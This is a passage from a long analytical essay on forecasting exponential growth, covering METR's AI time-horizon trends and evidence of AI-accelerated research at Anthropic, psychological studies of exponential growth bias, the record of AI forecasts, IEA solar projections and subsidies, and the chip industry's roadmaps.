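For people who write rules, the objection is weaker than it first seems. A month of software work costs far more than an hour, so someone estimating how much work AI will replace has good reason to count in hours. Someone worried about a specific ability, such as running a whole cyberattack unaided, can ask when a model will have it, and the answer does not depend on the unit.

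### An exponential or the start of an S-curve

METR compared several curves for the trend in time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic trend, the standard S-curve, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also warns that when an S-curve is fitted to data from only its early part, small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (the limits toward which the curves flatten).

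The current growth rate is weak evidence of where the limit lies. Suppose the best horizon is 16 hours and, without a limit, would double every four months, or 122 days. If growth follows an S-curve with a limit of 1,000 hours, the current doubling time is 124 days. If the limit is 100 hours, it is 145 days. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which includes all three. Two years later, the horizon would be 1,024 hours without a limit, about 510 hours with the higher limit, and about 92 hours with the lower one.

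Adding more S-curves makes the shape even harder to identify. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose argument Fisher and Severini trace, accepts that every technology eventually levels off. He holds that each one builds on its predecessors, and that this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth overall. That may describe the history of computing well, but a forecaster in the middle of one curve cannot tell whether the next will arrive in time to sustain the growth. In AI, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has recently driven gains in coding and mathematics. It works best where a computer can check the answer. This is a reason to expect slowing, since choosing a research direction has no quick test and trainers must wait longer to learn whether a longer project succeeded.

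An eventual limit on time horizons would not rule out a dangerous decade. If growth followed an S-curve that flattened at 1,000 hours, regulators would still have to deal with AI systems that can do tasks that take a person about six months of full-time work.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from the fact that AI models now help to build their successors. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the resulting loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe.

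The loop produces faster-than-exponential growth only if the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months, so the formula gives unlimited ability at a finite date, though something else would stop the growth first. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the remaining problems are harder, only about seven doublings fit into 40 months, against ten at a constant pace. A single permanent jump in research speed, from four-month to two-month doublings, only makes the exponential steeper. The dispute is therefore over whether better models speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements.

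The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR published its findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and Rodriguez gives its best guess as about 80%. It found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within 12 months,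 though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Doubling the speed of progress makes a much larger difference in hours than in index points. If 15 points a year correspond to an eightfold rise in time horizons, 30 points correspond to a 64-fold rise. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast then corresponds to a rise of between 15-fold and 512-fold a year. A forecast of task lengths based on this finding therefore has a very large Jensen gap.

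Outsiders cannot check the finding fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a company also spends on staff and on compute for experiments. But they imply different futures, because growth that depends on spending slows when spending stops increasing.

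The public part of the data is also consistent with more than one shape. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index in a comment on the forum LessWrong (*dprkay's Shortform*). A one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the points quite well. This would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and the jump would not compound.

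Tests of whether AI can do research unaided have had less dramatic results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that survived verification. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain. Newer models might do better, and AI can speed up research without working fully independently. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people.

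However, the work AI doesn't speed up limits how much it can accelerate research. If AI made four-fifths of research work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go only about 3.6 times faster, and the unchanged fifth would take up most of the time. AI's help is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks on their own, succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

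### Long tasks inside OpenAI

METR's curve can be compared with everyday research using the same OpenAI data. OpenAI first published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths in September 2026. In an essay that month, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam read them as flat. Using the longer series OpenAI released in November, he describes growth that is real but far slower than forecasters expected.

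Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. He also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's testers lacked background knowledge, but this would explain at most about a tenfold gap.

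If time horizons on real work also grow exponentially, such gaps close quickly. Even a hundredfold shortfall would take fewer than seven doublings to close, or a little over two years at four months each. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's numbers partly support him and partly support his opponents. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from drawing METR's type of curve through those estimates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

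| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 130 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved. The curve became flatter because agents improved far more on long tasks than they would have with a uniform gain. The implied 80% values are rough, since they lie far below the task lengths that OpenAI's two figures cover, and their match with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is partly luck. But they show how the same results can look like almost no progress to Naam and fast progress to someone who follows the 50% horizon.

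The relevant horizon depends on how much harm a failure does. A manager who hands work to an agent and never checks it needs a success rate even higher than 80%. A researcher who can recognise a failed attempt and throw it away is in the position of Taleb's cook. At 46% success, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 84% of the time. METR's results for GPT-5 show that real attempts are less independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it every time. The researcher must also be able to tell good work from bad, which is easy for a program that must run but hard for a choice of what to study next.

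## How people and expert panels forecast fast growth

Most people who must make decisions about a fast-growing technology guess how it will grow or ask experts, rather than fit a curve. Psychologists have measured exponential growth bias in such guesses since the 1970s.

### Guessing where a series will go

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the experiment that most later work cites. They showed people five years of an imaginary pollution index, which rose from 3 to 148, and asked them to predict its value in 1979, five years after the last value shown. The index multiplied by about 2.7 each year, so exponential extrapolation gives about 22,000. Nine out of ten participants guessed less than half of that.

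In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Han Timmers describe the pattern with a simple model in which people apply a constant growth factor that is much too small. Where the true factor is e^b, they use e^(βb), and β is typically below 0.2. On the pollution index, which grows by 172% a year, they typically continue the series at 22% a year or less. A longer run of data does not improve their extrapolations.

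The bias seems to extend to decisions about people's own money. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for it in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2012), more biased households had more short-term debt relative to their income, held less of their wealth in stocks and had a lower net worth. But Stango and Zinman had to infer the bias from a single question, and respondents were not paid for answering it correctly.

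Levy and Tasoff therefore paid for accuracy. They recruited 569 people from a representative American panel, gave them a week, and did not stop them from using calculators or asking friends. A typical question asked how much $100 would be worth after 20 periods at 10% interest per period. Levy and Tasoff assume that a person compounds only a fraction α of the interest and treats the rest as simple interest, so that each dollar seems to grow to

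(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

after T periods at interest rate i. If α is 1, the person gets the correct answer, $673. If α is 0, the person sees a straight line and answers $300. The median participant had an α of 0.53, which gives about $375. About a third were at zero, an estimate that Levy and Tasoff kept in the version published in 2016.

The bias did not decline with age or education. People with no bias had 62% more savings than fully biased people of similar income, education and age, but this correlation cannot show that the bias caused the difference. An adjustable graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate did not improve people's answers.

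People also underestimate how much help they need. In a separate laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff found that the average error cost participants $13.94, but they would pay only $5.76 for the right answer. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, also found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy. The paper distinguishes arithmetical difficulties from a mistaken idea of how growth works, which a pocket calculator does not correct.

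A fully biased person also misses the Jensen gap. In the earlier example of ten years' growth at either 10% or 50% a year, someone who sees only simple interest expects a doubling in one case and a sixfold rise in the other. The average is a fourfold rise, which is also what they expect at 30%. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore seems to them not to affect the average, so planning around one middle number seems safe.

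### Doubling times and dates

In March 2020, while Covid-19 cases were growing exponentially, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their paper, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), reports that participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%.

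A three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days, and that many people forget this, improved people's forecasts. So did asking them to estimate cases 15 days ahead in five three-day steps, which produced final estimates 173% higher than a single guess. Both measures made people somewhat more supportive of social distancing. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the warnings worked better than in earlier studies because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. If so, warnings may work less well for a technology that most people have not yet encountered.

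In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) presented the same facts in different wordings. They told 459 Swiss university students, all from fields outside science and technology, about a country with 974 cases, growing at a rate that would bring the total to about a million in 30 days. The students agreed not to use calculators.

| Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
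|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 26% a day: how many cases in 30 days? | 15,000 | about 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days: how many cases in 30 days? | 256,000 | about 1 million | 67% |
| Growth of 26% a day: how long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days: how long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

There are ten doublings in the 30 days. The median answers to the first two questions correspond to about four and eight.

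The wording of a question matters even more when people judge a measure that slows growth. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid over 30 days if precautions cut growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 985,000, but the median answer was 8,600. They also asked how much time the country would gain before it reached a million cases. The correct answer is 50 days, and the median answer was 60 days, or exactly 50 when they also gave growth as a doubling time. People will therefore value a delay about correctly if they think in dates but greatly undervalue it if they think in case numbers.

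Graphs with the right scale help people forecast exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people extrapolated epidemic curves. They did worst when the vertical axis was linear and came close to the target when it was logarithmic, meaning that each equal step up the axis multiplied the number of cases by the same factor. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. Inverting the quantity also helps, for example by reporting land per person instead of people per square kilometre. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar showed people falling series instead of rising ones, and the error shrank considerably.

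These results support Azhar's remark that humans evolved for a linear world, but they weaken the pace argument, because a regulator can ask for a doubling time and a date. Teichman and Zamir (2022) write that legal scholarship has hardly mentioned the bias, although it bears directly on several pressing legal issues.

In most of these experiments, the correct answer depends on the experimenter's assumption that growth will continue. A participant who expected the government to act on pollution before 1979 would have counted as biased in Wagenaar and Sagaria's study. Schonger and Sele (2021) concede in a footnote to *Intuition and exponential growth* that most real cases of such growth have a limit, so an S-curve may be the better model in the long run. Someone forecasting a technology such as AI has to judge both how fast growth compounds and how long it will continue, and the experiments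 mostly test only the first.

### The record of AI forecasts

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) judge that most attempts since the 1950s to forecast progress in AI were not very effective. They make an exception for a chart in the 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and concluded that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The computer Deep Blue beat him that year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the forecast worked because chess has a widely accepted rating, while most other forecasters tried to date the arrival of "machine intelligence", which nobody can measure.

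Later forecasters have mostly predicted numerical scores on tests. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published the results of a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores AI would achieve on four tests. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The other two measured how well AI recognises actions in videos and classifies images altered to fool it. The table compares the median forecasts for June 2022 with the outcomes.

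| Test | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach about 52% in 2025, which was three years too late. Their video forecast was closer, and they were too optimistic about altered images. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on the tests than the forecasters did.

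The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants, who included experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests), estimated how AI would score by mid-2025 on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The superforecasters had given the scores that AI reached a probability of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, while the experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI models also reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

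All four misses are in the same direction, but all four results depend on the same kind of AI model, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. If one burst of progress produced them all, the combined probability could be as high as about 1 in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12, so they were surprised, though perhaps not extraordinarily so.

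The institute's more recent expert panel has made the same kind of error. In its 2026 results, the median expert had forecast that AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, but it scored 33%. These experts had seen several years of rapid progress, and many must have known about the earlier misses.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. When they first graded it, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later grading raised this to about 75%. If the later figure covers the whole period since publication, progress after the first grading was faster than 75% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in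 March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace this would take about 35 months, until early 2028, and at 75% about 31 months, until late 2027. The delay would be between eight months and a year if the pace stays the same, but progress speeds up in the scenario.

The authors graded their own work, and "65% of the pace" combines several measures that could reasonably be weighted differently. Still, the scenario included enough numbers for its accuracy to be measured, which is unusual for a story about the future.

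On Metaculus, a website where volunteers publish and revise forecasts, the median dates for general AI have also moved later. Part of such a shift can happen simply because time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster is certain that an event will happen within ten years and thinks it equally likely in each of them, so the median date is five years away. If two years pass without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to six years after the start, a year later than before. A later median therefore does not by itself show that progress was slower than forecasters expected.

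### What explains the misses

Exponential growth bias explains less of this record than one might expect. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, Steinhardt's forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points by June 2022, then about 13 points a year on average over the next three years. They expected progress to accelerate, but much later than it did. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 is a clearer example, since she uses doubling times professionally. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, it implied a doubling roughly every five and a half months, close to the trend METR had estimated before its January revision. She allowed for compounding, but her growth rate was too low.

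A wrong model of progress explains more of the error. The MATH score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared days before the deadline. Google had trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, had it work through problems step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. A forecaster could not have predicted this by extending the line of earlier scores. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the forecast would have looked much better.

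Scores that cannot exceed 100% make forecasting harder. A score often stays low while the problems are too hard for the models, rises quickly once the models begin to solve them, and levels off near the top. Two forecasters who agree about the underlying progress can therefore disagree widely about the score in a particular month if they expect the steep rise to begin at different times.

For more than a century, people have misjudged growth by choosing models with no limit or with one set too low. Fisher and Severini recount how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to technology and then to thought itself, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolation, preferred S-curves. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off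 at about 72% of the population, though he admitted that later data could easily change his curve. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Bostrom used surveys of AI researchers to estimate that machines would probably match human intelligence by the middle of this century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those approached answered the more recent survey, and that about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's organisers. Researchers who think general AI is a serious prospect are more likely to attend such a conference and to fill in the form. This would make the forecast dates too early, so an expert survey can be too optimistic even if each expert underestimates compounding.

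The experts' low forecasts could also have been prudent. Someone who thinks a trend may well stall should forecast below it, and that forecast will be too low whenever the trend continues, so a single low forecast is no evidence of bias. But if forecasts are good medians, outcomes should be above them about half the time, at least over many unrelated questions. Progress was slower than forecast in the cases of Steinhardt's altered images and *AI 2027*. The participants in the 2022 tournament also expected too much of some climate technologies, such as green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

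Experts do not always underestimate technology, but expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how well language models would do on tests. There is therefore good reason to adjust a panel's median upward for questions of that kind today. The adjustment should be smaller for a question about when AI will transform the economy, because nobody has yet scored a comparable series of forecasts on that subject. Solar power forecasts are a better place to look for a lasting bias, since official forecasters published new ones almost every year and each can be compared with the amount of solar power actually installed.

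## Solar power and the subsidies behind its growth

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Officials and investors often treat its scenarios as the standard view of the energy future. The scenarios include projections of how many gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity the world will add each year. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sunlight.

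### Flat projections of a rising curve

| Edition of the *Outlook* | Solar capacity projected | Solar capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2018 | Additions fall to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2022 (net-zero scenario) | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 664–690 GW in 2025 |
| 2025 | Average of 540–650 GW a year to 2035 | 664–690 GW in 2025 |

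*Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Unearthed, which is published by the campaign group Greenpeace, gives the projections for 2015. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) gives the 2018 projection, and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives the 2025 range. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, energy researchers at LUT University in Finland, examined every edition from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that the IEA had projected total energy demand fairly accurately but had greatly underestimated solar power.

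Even the actual additions are uncertain. *New report*, from the trade body SolarPower Europe, estimates that 664 GW was added in 2025. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from the IEA research programme IEA PVPS, gives 698 GW, of which 90 GW was expert estimates. The programme later lowered its figure to 690 GW, according to Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026). On any of these counts, annual additions have grown by about 30% a year since 2015, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

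*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes a pattern in the errors. Each edition raised its starting point to the latest actual figure, then held annual additions roughly constant. By contrast, most people in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment expected the pollution index to keep climbing.

The IEA maintains that these were scenarios of what would happen if governments kept their current policies, not forecasts. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra describes this defence in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). He answers that the projections remain far too low after allowing for this, and that the defence implies governments adopted large unplanned subsidies every year. The net-zero scenario weakens the defence further, since it assumes whatever policies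 the goal requires. That scenario is not strictly wrong, because the world could still reach net zero with less solar power and more of something else. But AEI's *Hits and Misses* points out that a scenario has to be plausible to be useful, and the world passed this one's peak 15 years early on both 2025 counts in the table.

Other forecasters also underestimated solar power. Even Greenpeace, which wanted it to succeed, projected too little growth, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120–125 GW through 2024, but they had already reached about 135 GW when PV Tech published *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Because the error was so common, it suggests that forecasters shared a way of thinking about energy, rather than that the IEA was hostile to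 solar power.

Forecasts of flat annual solar additions may finally be right, though anyone who predicts no growth every year will be right when growth stops. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that annual additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The trade body expects them to fall by 8% in 2026, to 612 GW, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. The consultancy DNV expects a peak in 2026 and then several stable years, because grids in Europe and China cannot absorb all the power that panels produce at sunny times (PV Tech's *DNV* summarises its outlook). In November 2026 the IEA itself forecast about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026).

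The expected fall could be the flattening of an S-curve, but policy is also part of the cause. The trade body attributes the fall largely to a 24% drop in China after the government changed its rules. China installed 382 GW in 2025, so that drop would be about 92 GW, while installations in the rest of the world would grow by 14%, from 282 to about 322 GW. Business Today's *India saved $100 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years* describes the rule change as a shift from fixed prices for renewable power to auctions, in which developers compete to supply it and cannot count on a price in advance.

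### Forecasting from the cost of panels

Some researchers forecast costs instead of installations. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright published the observation that the cost of an aircraft falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The resulting learning curve is

C(x) = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−w),

where x is cumulative output (everything made so far), C₀ is the cost per unit when cumulative output was x₀, and w measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the percentage saved per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−w). For solar panels it has been about 20%, which makes w about 0.32. If a panel costs $1 a watt when the world has made 100 GW, it will cost $0.80 at 200 GW, $0.64 at 400 GW and $0.51 at 800 GW.

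Time does not appear in the formula. The cost falls by about 7% a year if cumulative output doubles every three years, but by only about 2% if it doubles every ten. A government that persuades people to buy panels sooner can therefore make the price fall faster, even if the learning rate stays the same.

In 2022, Rupert Way and three co-authors used such curves to make probabilistic cost forecasts, after testing the method on the past costs of more than 50 technologies. They also collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the large models that inform climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was never more than 6%, but costs fell by about 15% a year. Way and his co-authors concluded that the world would probably save trillions of dollars, compared with keeping its fossil-fuel system, if solar power, wind power, batteries and hydrogen equipment kept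 growing at their recent exponential rates for another decade.

The cost side of the forecast looks sound so far. Cumulative solar capacity has almost doubled twice since the end of 2020, which at a 20% learning rate implies a fall in cost of about 35%, and panel prices have roughly halved. But some of that fall comes from a price war rather than learning. Business Today reports that an excess of factories caused the price war and that more than 90% of major Chinese panel makers lost money in 2026, so current prices understate costs. The assumption of steady exponential growth looks less sound. Total capacity grew by about 30% in 2025, but 612 GW of additions in 2026 would mean growth of only about 21%. Way and his co-authors offered this growth path as a scenario rather than a prediction, much as the IEA did with its own.

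A learning curve does not by itself show that production made panels cheaper. Suppose that panels became 7% cheaper every year through general scientific progress, regardless of how many were sold, and that cumulative output doubled every three years. The data would show a constant learning rate of about 20%, even though nobody had learned anything from production. Causation can also run the other way, because cheaper panels attract more buyers. Finding out whether subsidies made panels cheap requires looking at what the subsidies paid for and why the cost fell.

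### Who paid for the expensive panels

Suppose the panels in the example above can compete without subsidies once they cost $0.51 a watt. Buyers of the 700 GW made before that point would spend about $457 billion, $98 billion more than the same panels would cost at the competitive price. Private buyers have little reason to pay this premium, because the benefit goes to later buyers. Governments paid it instead, one after another.

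The United States began using solar cells on satellites in 1958, since their price hardly mattered in orbit. After the 1973 oil crisis, it paid for research and bought panels in batches to increasingly strict specifications, then cut the budget sharply in the 1980s. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. It covered about half the cost at first, then reduced the subsidy in steps until it ended in 2005.

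Germany went further with a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price, called a feed-in tariff, for their electricity for 20 years. The first rate was about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price. From 2002 the rate offered to new systems fell by 5% a year, which pushed manufacturers to cut costs. The tariff covered every type of solar cell, so officials did not have to know which would win. They did have to choose solar power, and they set a much higher rate for it than for wind. The planning argument thus applies to the design of the panels but not to the decision to support them.

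German households paid for the subsidies through their electricity bills, while much of the manufacturing moved to China. Chinese local governments and state banks gave panel makers land and cheap credit, and at first most of the output went to Europe. China introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011 and now accounts for well over half of the world's installations. India is trying to repeat part of this with manufacturing incentives and rules that favour domestic panels. Business Today reports a projection that India's share of world panel production will nearly double to 17% in five years.

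In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated what had caused the cost of solar panels to fall by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They calculated how much physical factors such as the efficiency of the cells, the price of silicon and the size of the factories had each contributed, then attributed each change to research, economies of scale or learning on the factory floor. Trancik attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that created markets, mostly because larger markets led companies to do research and build bigger factories. Publicly funded research accounted for most of the rest.

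Breaking the fall in cost down into physical causes gives stronger evidence than a learning curve, because it does not depend on output and cost moving together. The case for crediting policy with the effect of larger markets is weaker. It assumes that private companies would have invested little without subsidised customers, but some panels were sold without subsidy, for remote telephone stations and pocket calculators. The 60% is therefore better read as the share of the fall in cost that came through growing markets, most of which governments had created.

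### Changing the date and changing the direction

Exponential growth can be partly a product of policy, so it does not by itself show that governments are powerless over a technology. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago uses renewable energy as an example of this to argue against the idea that technology follows a fixed course. Governments redirected money and engineering effort towards solar power, which the market had largely confined to satellites and remote sites.

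Subsidies probably only changed the date when solar panels became cheap, as a determinist can argue, because sunlight is free and silicon is abundant. But the date can matter a great deal. If the three doublings from 100 to 800 GW take nine years with subsidies and 30 without, subsidies bring cheap panels forward by 21 years, and the carbon dioxide that the power stations they replace would have emitted in that time would have stayed in the air for centuries. The determinist has a stronger argument about the limits of policy, because subsidies can move a technology along its learning curve faster but cannot guarantee that its costs will fall. Governments also supported nuclear power for decades, yet its construction costs rose in the United States and several other countries.

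It is also easier to speed up a technology than to slow one down. Germany could subsidise panels without anyone's permission, and every other country that bought them made them cheaper. A ban, however, becomes less effective with each country that refuses to join. Solar power is therefore poor evidence that a government could stop something that others want to build. It does show that ending support can slow a technology that still depends on it, as China's auctions appear to be doing. But ending support has less effect as costs fall, and people in countries with unreliable grids now buy rooftop panels largely because they are cheap.

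### An economic model of two competing paths

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) examines what a government should do when two versions of a technology compete for the same scientists. Each research success improves a version by one step. Either version may turn out to be harmful, which people discover only by using it. Once one version is ahead, the market sends more scientists to work on it, usually too many. Scientists who switch to the leader consider their own prospects but ignore that switching reduces the other version's chances more than it improves the leader's.

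However, spreading scientists more evenly is not always better, because improving the leading version until its benefits outweigh the damage also insures against harm. If each version has a 50% chance of being harmful and the harm is worth less than one and a half steps of progress, the market may even send too few scientists to the leader.

The answer is simpler when people know that the leading technology is harmful and the alternative is clean, as with coal and solar power. Suppose the leader is one step ahead and its harm is equivalent to 1.5 steps. By Gans's formulas, a second success for the leader would be worth a quarter of a step to society, while a first success for the clean alternative would be worth half a step. The clean alternative is the better investment whenever the harm exceeds one step.

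Gans compares four ways to restrain a harmful version when its harm is worth between one and two steps. A ban on research does worst, because people go on using the existing harmful version. A ban on use prevents this, but it also removes the incentive to improve that version until it is worth having. A tax equal to the harm preserves that incentive. Making companies pay for damage afterwards does at least as well as the tax, because it also makes them cautious about the other version, whose dangers nobody knows yet. If the other version is likely enough to be harmful too, the best policy in the model can be to subsidise the version known to be harmful, provided it has improved enough to be worth using.

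Production as well as research lowered the cost of solar power. In Gans's model only research improves a technology, so penalising the harmful version is enough to move scientists to the other one. When production also lowers costs, somebody has to buy the early, expensive units, and a tax on coal leads people to do so only if it is high enough to make them competitive. This is a reason to subsidise the clean version as well as tax the dirty one.

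Gans's case against bans also depends on the size of the harm. If the harm exceeds two steps, no improvement in the model makes the harmful version worth using, and the case for prohibition becomes stronger. The rare catastrophe in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is an extreme case, for which they preferred a hard limit over liability.

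## Computer chips, industry planning and export controls

Governments made solar panels cheap largely by paying people to buy them. Computer chips have improved faster and for longer, and the companies did much of the planning themselves. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the trend became known as Moore's law. It describes what companies have achieved, not a law of nature, and it lasted for decades partly because they organised themselves to keep it going.

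### The industry's roadmaps

Each new generation of chips needs finer lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, as well as purer chemicals and better testing equipment. Separate companies make these products, which all have to be ready at about the same time. A chemical company that develops a product for the next machines will lose its investment if they arrive five years late. Moving ahead together is an equilibrium, since no company gains by dropping out alone, but everyone waiting for everyone else is also an equilibrium.

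From 1992 the American industry's trade association published roadmaps to solve this problem. Engineers from chip makers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories agreed on what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve in each year for about the next 15 years. Associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The tables marked in red any requirement that no known method could meet in production, and engineers called a solid block of these entries the "red brick wall". Suppliers could use it to see where a solution would find customers.

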